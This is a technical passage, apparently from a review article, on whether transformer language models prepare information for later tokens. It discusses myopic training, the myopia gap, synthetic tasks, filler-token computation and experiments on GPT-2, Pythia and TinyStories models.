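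The source of natural text would have far more states than a residual stream has dimensions, so a transformer would need to compress its beliefs about them. Some of the same researchers studied one way to do this in *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026). They combined the outputs of five independent sources, each with a three-dimensional state, into single tokens. A joint belief about all five sources would need 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs need only 10 in total. The transformer used about 10, even when it had room for all 242.

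When the researchers added noise that made the five beliefs depend on one another, the network still learned the compact form first, although this made its predictions worse, and added dimensions only later in training. A real model might likewise lack information that an ideal observer would keep. But these experiments too didn't test for information that is useful only for predicting later tokens, because each separate belief corresponded to its own next-token probabilities.

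*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available language models with up to about 9 billion parameters, rather than specially trained networks. Without further training, the models were given sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. By the end of each sequence, regression could recover the beliefs from the language models' hidden states, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the hidden Markov model and the language model.

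Some of that accuracy is misleading, because for most types of source the regression also did surprisingly well on sequences without the long-range structure. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, also typically predicted only about as well as an observer who remembers the last three to five letters. For two of the four types of source, though, the hidden states gave a better estimate of the beliefs than even the true next-token probabilities could, so they held some information beyond the next token.

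The researchers then changed the part of the hidden states that represented the belief, and the models' predictions moved toward those the new belief implied. But changing a belief usually changes its next-token probabilities too, so this doesn't show that the extra information matters. The researchers therefore also changed beliefs in a direction that left those probabilities the same. In the Qwen and Llama models, later layers preserved the change if it was made late enough in the network. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the change affects any prediction after the current one. The sequences were also artificial, so the result doesn't show how much such information the models carry when they read ordinary text.

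## Cutting off the signal from later tokens: the method and tests on artificial tasks

To find out whether the signal from later tokens shapes hidden states, Wu and colleagues developed a way to train a model without that signal and compared it with an ordinary model. They tried this on artificial tasks where they could decide exactly what each prediction required.

### What counts as a myopic model

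Suppose again that each position has its own copy of the weights. Wu and colleagues call the copies $\tilde\theta_1,\dots,\tilde\theta_n$ myopic if each one is the best choice for its own next token, given the copies before it:

$$\tilde\theta_i\in\arg\min_{\theta_i}\ \ell_i(\tilde\theta_1,\dots,\tilde\theta_{i-1},\theta_i)\qquad\text{for every } i$$

In the Eiffel Tower sentence, the weights at "Tower" would minimize only the loss on "is". The weights at "in" would minimize the loss on "Paris", using whatever states the earlier positions had produced.

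A real transformer has one set of weights for all positions, which makes myopia harder to define. Choosing a single $\theta$ to minimize the sum of $\ell_i(\theta,\dots,\theta)$ would just be ordinary training, because changing $\theta$ also changes what the earlier positions store. So the definition for shared weights separates the weights' effect on the past from their effect on the present:

$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

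The earlier positions keep using $\tilde\theta$, and only the position making the prediction uses $\theta$. A model is myopic if, with its past states held fixed, no other choice of $\theta$ would lower the total loss.

The myopia gap compares the best model of this kind with the best model of any kind. If $M$ is the set of all myopic weights, the gap is

$$\min_{\tilde\theta\in M}\ell(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta)-\min_{\theta}\ell(\theta,\dots,\theta)$$

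The gap can't be negative, because the second minimum also covers every model in $M$. Formally, the breadcrumbs hypothesis is that this gap is small.

### A gain now and a cost later

With only two positions and separate weights, the gap splits into two parts. Let $\theta_1^*$ and $\theta_2^*$ be the weights of the best ordinary model:

$$\underbrace{\ell_1(\tilde\theta_1)-\ell_1(\theta_1^*)}_{\text{gain now},\ \le 0}\;+\;\underbrace{\ell_2(\tilde\theta_1,\tilde\theta_2)-\ell_2(\theta_1^*,\theta_2^*)}_{\text{cost later},\ \ge 0}$$

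The gain is negative because ignoring the future lowers the loss at position 1. In the earlier example with features A and B, the gain was −0.10 nats, and the loss at later positions rose by 0.30 nats. Wu and colleagues call these two changes the myopia bonus and the myopia malus. For longer texts, they switch one position at a time to myopic weights, choose the best weights for all later positions after each switch, and add up the changes in loss.

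The gap doesn't show a gain and a drawback that nearly cancel. It also describes the best possible models rather than one that somebody has trained. An ordinary model could prepare a great deal even if a myopic model would do equally well another way, for instance by looking up the same information when it is needed.

To study a particular model with weights $\theta^*$, Wu and colleagues define the local myopia bonus:

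$$\hat c(\theta^*)=\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*)-\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*,\theta)\Big)$$

This is how much the current predictions could improve if the model still supplied the past states, but a second set of weights made the predictions and did not have to prepare for later tokens. Estimating it takes one additional training run, whereas computing the exact bonus would take a number of runs that grows with the length of the text.

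A trade-off can show up in the local bonus even when the gap is small. In the version of the earlier example where the gap was only 0.01 nats, an ordinary model that stores B has a local bonus of 0.10. Prediction and storage may often compete in this way, since *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey et al., 2026) found that transformers predict better when the two have separate streams.

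But the local bonus measures how much next-token performance a model gives up, not how much it prepares for later tokens. A model with room for both A and B can store B for later and still have a bonus of zero. The bonus can also be positive without any preparation if training stopped before the model had learned to predict the next token as well as it could.

### Blocking the signal inside attention

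Information moves between positions only through attention, so Wu and colleagues block the signal there. At each layer, they copy the hidden states and detach the copies, so backpropagation treats them as fixed numbers. Each position computes the keys and values of earlier positions from the detached copies, and its own key and value from its live hidden state. The same information is still available to it, but its prediction error no longer propagates back to the hidden states of earlier positions.

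The computer can do this for all positions at once. Let the rows of $X$ be the hidden states. Multiplying $X$ by three learned matrices gives the queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and attention weights come from comparing queries with keys. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde V$ be the substitute keys and values. Leaving out the mask that hides later positions, myopic attention is

$$A=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(Q\tilde K^{\top}+\operatorname{diag}\!\big(Q(K-\tilde K)^{\top}\big)\right),\qquad Y=A\tilde V+\operatorname{diag}(A)\,(V-\tilde V)$$

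where diag keeps the entries on a matrix's diagonal and sets the rest to zero. The entry of $A$ in row *i* and column *j* is the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ that position *i* gives to position *j*, and row *i* of $Y$ is the result at position *i*. The diagonal corrections put the live key and value back wherever a position reads itself.

In myopic training, the copies equal the originals, so $K-\tilde K$ and $V-\tilde V$ are zero and the formula gives the same output as ordinary attention. A myopic transformer therefore makes the same predictions as an ordinary one with the same weights, and only the gradient differs. The same formula is also used to estimate the local bonus, but there $\tilde K$ and $\tilde V$ come from a separate, frozen model.

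Where the gradient is cut affects how the key and value matrices are trained. Wu and colleagues detach the hidden states before computing keys and values from them, so a prediction error still trains these matrices to read from earlier positions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes a version that stops the gradient after the keys and values are computed, so the matrices learn only from positions reading themselves. A model trained that way could do worse partly because it reads earlier positions poorly, and not only because those positions prepare less for later tokens.

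### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Wu and colleagues' Theorem 13, which an earlier section described in outline, concerns whether this kind of training arrives at a myopic model. Let $f(\tilde\theta,\theta)$ be the sum in the definition for shared weights, with $\tilde\theta$ at the earlier positions and $\theta$ at the present one. Each step of myopic training is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla_\theta f(\tilde\theta,\theta)\Big|_{\tilde\theta=\theta=\theta^{(t)}}$$

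where $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient treats the past as fixed, but after each step the earlier positions use the new weights too. If $f$ is forward-biased, strongly convex and smooth (its gradient changes at a limited rate), then for some step size the weights converge to a $\tilde\theta$ that satisfies the definition.

In the proof, each step brings any two sets of weights closer together by at least a fixed proportion, so every starting point leads to the same solution. Forward bias is needed because the past weights change at every step. If the losses depended too strongly on them, an update that lowered the loss for the old past weights might raise it for the new ones, and training might never converge.

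Real networks are far from meeting these assumptions. Their loss can't have a single lowest point, because swapping two units in a feedforward block, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the output. Every good solution therefore has many equally good rearrangements, and there may also be solutions that work differently. Myopic training of a real transformer may stop at weights that small changes can't improve but a large change could. The difference in loss between two trained models is therefore only an estimate of the myopia gap, because it also includes any improvement that myopic training missed.

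### Storing sines for later

Wu and colleagues designed their main artificial task so that preparation would be useful later and useless now. At each of 64 positions, the model receives a random number $x_n$ from a standard normal distribution and a coin $z_n$, which is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. It has to output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

If the coin at position 20 is 0, the model only has to repeat $x_{20}$. If it is 1, the answer is the sum of sin(10*x*) over the inputs at positions 10 to 19. Because this sum leaves out the current input, and the numbers and coins are independent, computing the sine of the current number doesn't help with the current prediction, either directly or indirectly.

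A two-layer transformer could do the task in two ways:

| | Preparing in advance | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 computes | $\sin(10x_n)$ | nothing |
| Layer 2 reads | the last ten sines | the last ten inputs |
| Layer 2 computes | their sum if the coin is 1, otherwise $x_n$ | ten sines and their sum if the coin is 1, otherwise $x_n$ |

Preparing the sines in advance is much easier than the brute-force method. Between −3 and 3, where nearly all the inputs fall, sin(10*x*) goes through more than nine full waves, so computing it for even one input takes a good part of a small network's capacity. In the brute-force method, one layer has to keep ten inputs apart and apply this function to each. If the sines are already computed, attention can do most of the remaining computation by averaging the ten positions with equal weights.

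The researchers trained an ordinary and a myopic model for each of four values of *p*, with 30 million sequences per model. They then fitted linear probes, regressions that read a quantity out of the hidden states. Before the first layer of the ordinary models, the state at position *n* was correlated only with $x_n$. After layer 1 it also held $\sin(10x_n)$, but none of the earlier sines. After layer 2 it held the earlier ones too, and the individual numbers in the state showed that these all lay along a single direction, as they would if the model had stored only their sum. Preparing in advance would produce this pattern.

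The probes couldn't have computed the sines themselves, because a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and the correlation between *x* and sin(10*x*) is below $10^{-20}$. The myopic models' hidden states looked more like what a crude version of the brute-force method would produce.

The losses differed greatly as well. They are Huber losses, which grow with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. Wu and colleagues divided them by *p*, because the sines matter only when the coin is 1:

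| *p* | Chance that a stored sine is never needed | Ordinary loss | Myopic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

For comparison, always answering zero when the coin is 1 gives a loss of 1.26. The myopic models did only slightly better than that, and at *p* = 1 they did no better.

The result for *p* = 0.01 is the most surprising. A sine is useful only if the coin comes up 1 at least once in the next ten positions, and the chance that it never does is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. The ordinary model stored the sines anyway. One possible explanation is that repeating $x_n$ is so easy that layer 1 has plenty of capacity left to store them, so even a rare benefit is enough.

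Wu and colleagues conclude that the task has an inherently high myopia gap, but that doesn't quite follow from their definition. A model with zero loss would count as myopic however much it prepared for later tokens, because its loss couldn't be any lower, and the gap would be zero. The ordinary models come close to zero loss, so they come close to meeting the definition. The large difference in the table is between the models that the two kinds of training find. It is good evidence that the signal from later positions makes the model store the sines, but it doesn't show that the model sacrifices any accuracy to do so.

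### Finding what follows an "A"

Rofin and colleagues designed another test, which needs no difficult function. Each text starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. The second half is ten copies of the token that most often followed "A" in the first half, or a random mixture of the tied tokens if there is a tie. If the first half is A B C A B A C B A B, B follows "A" three times and C follows it once, so the second half consists only of B.

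The natural solution resembles an induction head. Layer 1 marks each position that comes right after an "A", and layer 2 finds the most common token at the marked positions. In ordinary text such a mark could be a breadcrumb, but it can't be one in the first half of these texts because the next token there is random.

Two-layer models with myopic training could not learn the task. The layer-1 mark does not affect the current prediction, so without the signal from the second half, training does not reward the model for making it. Since Rofin and colleagues cut the signal after the keys and values, the models may have failed partly because they were poorly trained to read the marks, but even a model that read them perfectly would need the marks to be there.

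### Multiplication

Multiplication is closer to what people would ask a language model to do. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer the size of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, on 10 million products of numbers with up to eight digits. They wrote the digits in reverse order and padded each number with zeros to a fixed length. With factors padded to four digits, 12 × 34 = 408 becomes "2 1 0 0 * 4 3 0 0 = 8 0 4 0 0 0 0 0". An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

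Both kinds of training gave almost perfect results when either number had at most three digits, and both failed completely on two eight-digit numbers. Between these extremes, the results differed. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model got 99% right and the myopic one 26%. With the order reversed, they got 51% and 41%. So a model trained myopically can still do a fair amount of arithmetic, and how much the missing signal matters depends on the order of the two numbers as well as their lengths.

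### Computing on filler tokens

The zeros also made it possible to test whether models compute while processing tokens that carry no useful information. Pre-caching is especially easy to identify on such filler tokens, for example a row of dots between a question and its answer. The next dot is trivial to predict, so any difficult computation at the dots must be for later tokens.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that transformers can learn to use filler tokens in this way. In one of their tasks, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must determine whether it contains three strings whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three strings qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. A transformer could solve this by using each dot to add one pair of strings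 and check whether the list contains a third that completes the sum. At the final position, it then only has to check whether any dot produced a match.

On lists of 12 three-digit strings, a small four-layer model got 100% right with filler tokens (dots) and 66% without them, even though the model without them made five times as many passes through the training data. In a second task, the model had to undo a change to the digits in a list and count matching pairs, but only the last input token specified the change. The advantage was smaller in this task, where the best runs reached 93.6% with filler tokens and 78.7% without them.

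To check whether the dots held useful results, the researchers froze all of a trained 3SUM model except its last attention layer and retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily as more dots became available, and reached 98% with about 60% of them. Like any other preparation, work on filler tokens lets the model do more calculations in parallel but can't lengthen the longest chain of calculations.

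The models learned to use the dots only with help from worked solutions, which listed the sums of pairs and replaced the dots in half of the training texts. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 strings stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Worked solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help either. The signal from the answer could reach the dots, but it wasn't enough to teach the models to use them.

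This also weakens the result as evidence for pre-caching. In the worked solutions, the sum of a pair is the next thing to predict, so the ordinary next-token loss trains the model to compute it. Since the same weights operate at every position, the model may carry this skill over to the dots. The signal from the answer may then have only needed to train the model to keep computing the sums there and to read the results.

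Pfau and colleagues noted that commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler tokens on common question-answering and mathematics tests. Newer models do benefit from them. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made Anthropic's Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems without written reasoning, adding filler such as a row of counting numbers before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that large models hold intermediate steps of the calculation at filler positions, and that researchers can decode these steps, which affect the answer. But commercial models have also had training beyond next-token prediction, and these results don't show which stage taught them to use filler tokens.

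Wu and colleagues' multiplication test is more informative about the cause, because it included no worked solutions and compared training with and without the signal from later tokens. They used numbers of at most five digits and padded them with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The model reads the extra zeros after the second number when it has already seen both numbers but hasn't started the answer, so it could use them to work on the product.

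The ordinary model did better with the longer filling, and got 99% of the products of two five-digit numbers right. The myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5% on the same products, and from 98% to 43% even on products of two four-digit numbers.

Failing to compute at the extra zeros can't by itself explain why the myopic model got worse, since the shorter version had no extra zeros to compute at. Wu and colleagues suggest that a longer input also makes it harder for attention to find the relevant digits. The ordinary model faced the same difficulty and still improved, which supports their view that it learned to use the zeros. This result doesn't show what the model computed there, because they didn't look for partial products in its hidden states.

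## Cutting off the signal from later tokens in natural language

The artificial tasks were designed so that preparing for later tokens would help. In natural text, information that helps with later tokens often helps with the next one too, and the model can get much of what it needs at a later position from the words themselves. Myopic training might therefore raise the loss very little on natural text. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained ordinary and myopic models on natural text and compared their losses.

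### Four versions of GPT-2

They used the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, and started from random weights. The training text was 4.6 million sequences from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset built from search queries and web pages. They cut the sequences to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, and went through them once, which comes to about 290 million tokens. The four models differed in what a position could get from the positions before it:

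| Model | What a position gets from earlier ones | Loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | states shaped by their own loss and by later losses | 3.28 | 26.6 |
| Myopic | states shaped only by their own loss | 3.40 | 30.0 |
| Local myopic | states of the finished ordinary model | 3.26 | 26.0 |
| No access to the past | nothing | 5.33 | 206 |

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 30 means the model does as well, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 30 tokens. Myopic training raises perplexity from 26.6 to 30.0, an increase of about 13%.

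The last model in the table still has all 12 layers, but Wu and colleagues set the keys and values of earlier positions to zero, so it predicts each next token from the current one alone. Compared with this model, the ordinary model gains 2.05 nats from the earlier text and the myopic model gains 1.93. The difference of 0.12 nats is about 6% of the ordinary model's gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model of this size does little pre-caching, and that the features it computes for the next token are mostly useful for later tokens as well.

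The other 94% can't all come from breadcrumbs, though. A position can also benefit from earlier ones just by reading the words there. If the last two words were "the United", the next is probably "States" or "Kingdom", and predicting this requires no computation at "the". One could separate the two effects by training a model in which every layer can read only the raw tokens at earlier positions. Any advantage of the myopic model over that one would be due to breadcrumbs. Wu and colleagues didn't include such a model, so their result bounds how much pre-caching contributes at this scale but doesn't show how much breadcrumbs contribute.

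The local myopic model's loss is only 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's. This difference is an estimate of how much accuracy the ordinary model gives up on the next token. It may be partly chance, because Wu and colleagues report one loss for each model and don't say how much the losses vary between repeated runs.

Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that preparing for later tokens does little harm to next-token prediction in GPT-2 small. The average loss is 0.12 nats higher without the signal from later tokens, and only 0.02 nats lower when the model is freed from preparing. The two figures come from different comparisons and can't simply be subtracted, but they are what one would expect if most positions had enough capacity to predict the next token and prepare for later ones.

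### Ahead at the start, behind later

Wu and colleagues also measured the loss at each position in the sequence. They moved a 64-token window along a 100,000-token sample from PG-19, a collection of old books, so that the same words appeared at many positions. This makes the comparison between positions less noisy. Both models did worse on the books than on the kind of text they had been trained on, with average losses of 4.67 and 4.77 nats, but the gap between the models, 0.10 nats, was nearly the same on both kinds of text.

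The myopic model did better at the beginning of the window and then quickly fell behind. At position 1 there are no earlier states to read, so the ordinary model can't benefit from preparation. But preparing for later positions already takes up capacity that the myopic model can use to predict the next token. By position 40, both models can read 39 earlier states. Training shaped the ordinary model's states partly to help later positions, while the myopic model's states contain only what helped each position predict its own next token.

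The myopic model's early lead is separate evidence that preparing for later tokens makes predictions of the immediate next token somewhat less accurate. The average gap also understates the difference later in the text, because it includes the early positions where the myopic model is ahead.

In a 64-token text, a position has on average about 32 later predictions that it could help with, compared with about 1,000 in a 2,048-token text. Most of those 1,000 are far away, and a feature computed at one position may do little for them, but small benefits can add up. Wu and colleagues used sequences of at most 64 tokens, so we can't tell from their results whether the gap keeps growing over a longer text or levels off.

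At the end of a text, preparing for later tokens is useless. Wu and colleagues suggest switching to a locally myopic model there, or at any token where immediate accuracy is especially important. For GPT-2 small, switching would lower the loss by about 0.02 nats per token on average.

### Would more training close the gap?

The ordinary and myopic models trained for the same number of steps. A reviewer of *Distillation of Do language models plan for future tokens* (2024), a summary of the research on the forum LessWrong, asked whether this put the myopic model at a disadvantage. One of the researchers replied that nobody knew how to measure such a disadvantage, so equal training was the fairest choice they could think of. If the myopic model was at a disadvantage, the true gap would be even smaller, which would strengthen their claim that GPT-2 does little pre-caching.

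More training seems unlikely to close the gap between the ordinary and myopic models, judging by the task with the sines. In that task, the ordinary model reached a loss near zero long before the end of training, while the myopic model made no progress during the whole run.

This doesn't answer the question for natural text, where the myopic model did learn and both models were probably still improving after one pass through the data. Longer training could narrow the gap between them if myopic training is just slower, or widen it if an ordinary model learns simple ways of predicting the next token before more complicated ways of preparing for later ones.

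### The gap in larger models

The gap might be small because the model was small. To test this, Wu and colleagues used Pythia, a series of openly available language models, in sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each size both ways on the same 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. The myopia gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upward. They plot the losses without listing the values, but describe pre-caching as no longer negligible in the larger models. The myopic models also fell further behind on standard language benchmarks as size increased.

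Ten million short sequences are too few to train the larger models from scratch, so Wu and colleagues, unlike in the GPT-2 experiment, started from the published Pythia models, which had already gone through ordinary pretraining. At the first step of myopic training, the model has the same weights as the ordinary one and makes the same predictions, so the gap between them is zero. A gap appears only as training changes the weights without the signal from later tokens.

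Starting from an ordinary model can bias the result in either direction. The myopic model might keep much of the preparation it has already learned, because myopic training doesn't specifically remove features that are useful only later if they don't interfere with predicting the next token. The measured gap would then be too small. But updates that improve next-token prediction could also damage these features by accident, and the model would have little time to learn other ways of getting the same information. The gap would then be too large, because it would include the effect of disrupting a model that relied on preparation, which wouldn't occur in a model trained myopically from the start.

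The second effect could also grow with model size. If larger models have learned to prepare more for later tokens, their performance could drop more when myopic training disrupts that preparation. A larger drop would still be evidence that larger models pre-cache more, but it would be weaker evidence of how well a large model could do if it had never received the signal from later tokens.

Other settings changed with size as well:

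| Pythia model | Learning rate | Sequences per update | Number of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M and 31M | 0.0004 | 512 | about 20,000 |
| 70M and 160M | 0.00012 | 512 | about 20,000 |
| 410M | 0.00012 | 256 | about 39,000 |
| 1B and 1.4B | 0.00012 | 128 | about 78,000 |
| 2.8B | 0.00008 | 64 | about 156,000 |

The number of updates is 10 million sequences divided by the number of sequences per update. Wu and colleagues used the same settings for both kinds of training at each model size, so the existence of a gap doesn't depend on the settings. Its growth with model size might depend on them, because the largest model went through about eight times as many updates as the 70-million-parameter model, and each update could have removed some of the original preparation. The two smallest models had a learning rate more than three times as high as the next two, which may be one reason they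 don't fit the trend.

Wu and colleagues also made a measurement that doesn't depend on fine-tuning. They took copies of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model saved throughout its pretraining and split the gradient into two parts, one from each position's effect on its own next token and the other from its effect on later tokens. The first part was consistently larger. This fits Veedrac's expectation that much of the computation at a position serves the next token, even in the lower layers.

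Still, the size of a gradient at one moment doesn't determine how much it changes the model over a training run. A small gradient that keeps the same direction for thousands of steps can move the weights further than a larger one that keeps changing direction. The measurement therefore can't show how much of the finished model is due to the signal from later tokens.

No one appears to have published a myopia gap for a model with more than 2.8 billion parameters, or for any of the leading models of recent years. The largest model trained myopically from scratch on natural text appears to be GPT-2 small. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports similar-looking gaps for models with 125 and 400 million parameters, but it blocks the signal between groups of layers instead of between positions. With the layers divided into four groups, the loss rose by 0.074 to 0.132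 nats in the smaller model and by 0.062 to 0.112 in the larger one, depending on the design. The smaller gaps in the larger model don't contradict the Pythia result, because the signal from later losses can still reach earlier positions through the attention inside each group.

### A much larger gap on children's stories

Rofin and colleagues trained even smaller models on TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories that GPT-4 wrote in very simple language. Their ordinary models reached an average loss of 2.53 nats and their myopic models 3.29. This gap of 0.76 nats is more than six times the gap for GPT-2 and means that myopic training more than doubled perplexity, from 12.6 to 26.8. Losses varied by about 0.10 nats between ordinary runs and about 0.02 between myopic ones, so chance can't explain the gap.

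The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | GPT-2 on MS MARCO | Small models on TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Text | from search queries and web pages | simple stories |
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Numbers in each hidden state | 768 | 128 |
| Length of each text | 64 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Training | about 9,000 updates, 290 million tokens | 1,000 updates, 66 million tokens |
| Where the signal is cut | before keys and values | after keys and values |
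| Ordinary loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Myopia gap | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Not counting the vocabulary vectors, the TinyStories models have about 0.8 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small. If the gap depended only on model size and grew with it, as the Pythia results might suggest, these models should have had a tiny gap. So at least one of the other differences must matter a great deal.

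The text could be one reason for the difference. Simple stories repeat the same few characters and objects, so a model can often predict a word by finding where it occurred before and copying what followed. An induction head does this using information stored at earlier positions, but myopic training rewards storing that information only if it also helps predict the next token. In more varied text, such copying may account for less of the benefit of context. Neither group tested this explanation. Rofin and colleagues found that their models could learn simple grammar without the signal from later tokens, so the difference must come from something in the stories other than simple grammar.

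The number of layers could matter too. If earlier positions haven't prepared some piece of information, the current position has to work it out from the raw words, and a four-layer model has few steps to do that, a third as many as GPT-2 small. The short training may also have increased the gap. The myopic models were behind from very early on, but after only 1,000 updates it is hard to tell whether a model can't learn something or just learns it slowly.

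### Where the two methods cut the signal

The other candidate is the difference in method from the previous section. In Wu and colleagues' version, as their appendix confirms, an error in predicting "Paris" can still train the key and value matrices to read the state at "Tower". In Rofin and colleagues' version, by their description, it can't, and the matrices are trained only on each position's attention to itself. But the information worth extracting from the current position may differ from that worth extracting from a position ten words back.

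With the later cut, the model can still learn some ways to use earlier tokens. The query, which helps determine how much a position attends to each earlier one, still learns from every position it reads, and so do the weights that process attention's output. In one of Rofin and colleagues' artificial tasks, the first half of each text is random and the second half repeats the first half's most common token. A model can solve this task by attending equally to all earlier tokens. Their ordinary and myopic models both solved it perfectly, so this form of myopic training still allows simple kinds of attention.

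Natural text requires many more ways of reading earlier positions, and the cut could make some of them harder to learn. In that case, part of the 0.76 nats would reflect worse reading of earlier positions rather than the loss of pre-caching. The size of that part is unknown because neither group trained the same model with both cuts. Doing so on TinyStories would take little compute because the models are small.

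### Which number measures preparation?

Wu and colleagues interpret the GPT-2 results to mean that the ordinary model makes no significant trade-off between predicting the next token and preparing for later ones. Their reasons are that the gap of 0.12 nats is small compared with the 2.05 nats the model gains from context, and that the local bonus of 0.02 is close to zero.

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter, who admitted to not having read it very closely, argued that the gap is probably more relevant than the local bonus and shows "a pretty non-trivial effect". They added that a small average effect on natural language doesn't rule out a large one on particular tasks. Another commenter expected the effect to grow considerably with scale, and guessed that a myopic model trained with as much computation as GPT-4 might perform only as well as GPT-3, though no experiment has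 come close to testing this.

Part of the disagreement comes from asking two different questions, whether a model sacrifices accuracy on the next token and how much it prepares for later ones. The local bonus measures the sacrifice, and GPT-2 small sacrifices very little. But a model with spare capacity can pre-cache without any sacrifice, so a bonus near zero doesn't mean that GPT-2 small prepares little.

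The gap comes closer to measuring whether later tokens shape hidden states, because it compares a model that received the training signal from those tokens with one that didn't. The commenter has the better argument on that question. But the gap leaves out any preparation that a myopic model can replace by looking things up, and it may include losses with other causes, such as slower learning or poorly trained keys and values.

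Whether 0.12 nats is small also depends on the comparison. A model that sees only the current token is a very weak baseline, since almost any use of context beats it by a wide margin. Over a full sequence of 64 tokens, 0.12 nats per token adds up to about 7.7 nats, so the ordinary model typically gives the whole text about 2,000 times as much probability as the myopic one. Neither comparison shows whether the lost accuracy is spread evenly over ordinary words or concentrated in a few places where preparation is essential. The multiplication results suggest that the loss can be very uneven, since myopic training made no difference on small numbers but a large difference on some of the longer ones.

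Before these experiments, *How LLMs are and are not myopic* had proposed blocking the signal inside attention to make models easier to interpret. The gap measures how much worse a model predicts text when this is done. At the scale of GPT-2 small, it is 13% in perplexity on short texts. Estimating it for a model of the size people now use would take at least two training runs from scratch, one ordinary and one myopic, on texts much longer than 64 tokens.

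## Which part of the training signal produced a given feature

The myopia gap is one number for a whole model, so we can't use it to tell which features exist because of later tokens, or whether a feature that looks like preparation arose for another reason. Rofin and colleagues developed a way to follow individual features through training and work out which errors produced them.

One group of researchers wanted to explain why models compute features that they don't need for the next token. They call a feature useless for next-token prediction if it is possible to predict the next token optimally without it. In a record of a board game, for example, the color of a piece may not affect which moves are legal next, yet researchers can often decode it from the model's hidden states.

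### Three routes for the training signal

The method starts from a single hidden state, such as the one at "Tower" after layer 1 in "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Rofin and colleagues divide the gradient according to how it reaches the weights:

- The direct signal comes from the loss on "is" and passes through this state.
- The pre-cached signal comes from the losses on "in" and "Paris" and also passes through this state, because later positions attend to it.
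- The shared signal doesn't pass through this state at all.

To separate them, the researchers compute the gradient twice, once normally and once with the state detached, as in myopic training. The difference between the two is the part that passed through the state. Let $L_j$ be the loss at position *j*, and let $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ be the same loss with the state at position *i* detached ("sg" stands for stop-gradient). Then

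$$\text{direct}=\nabla_\theta L_i-\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{sg}}$$

$$\text{pre-cached}=\sum_{j>i}\left(\nabla_\theta L_j-\nabla_\theta L_j^{\text{sg}}\right)$$

$$\text{shared}=\sum_{j}\nabla_\theta L_j^{\text{sg}}$$

When the three are added up, the detached terms cancel and the full gradient remains, so the split leaves nothing out.

A training signal can put a feature in a state it never passes through, because the network uses the same weights at every position. Suppose the training data also include photo captions such as "Eiffel Tower Paris". Here the city comes right after "Tower", so the loss on that word trains the network to look up the city as soon as it has read the landmark's name. The same weights perform the same lookup in "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", where the next word is "is". The model would therefore store the city at "Tower" in this sentence even if the loss on later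 words had never sent a signal back to that state.

A feature that doesn't help predict the next token isn't necessarily preparation for later ones. The model may compute it only because it learned to do so at positions where the feature does help. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing, and it doesn't clearly fit under either pre-caching or breadcrumbs. Breadcrumbs are features that help with the present prediction, whereas a feature that appears through circuit sharing may not help with any prediction in the text at hand.

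### Two meanings of "pre-cached"

Rofin and colleagues took the term "pre-caching" from Wu and colleagues but use it differently. Wu and colleagues mean computation that is useful only later, whereas Rofin and colleagues define the pre-cached signal only by its route. If the city feature at "Tower" slightly improves the prediction of "is", the loss on "Paris" can still strengthen the feature through a pre-cached signal. A positive pre-cached signal therefore doesn't show that a feature is useless for predicting the next token.

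The labels also depend on which hidden state we choose. In the two-layer model, the signal from the loss on "Paris" passes through the state at "in" after layer 2 and then back to the computation at "Tower". Wu and colleagues would count this as an off-diagonal term. But the signal is direct relative to the state at "in", because "Paris" is the next token there, and shared relative to the state at "Eiffel" after layer 1, because it never passes through that state. So the shared signal for one position can include a lot of preparation at other positions.

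### Adding up influence over a training run

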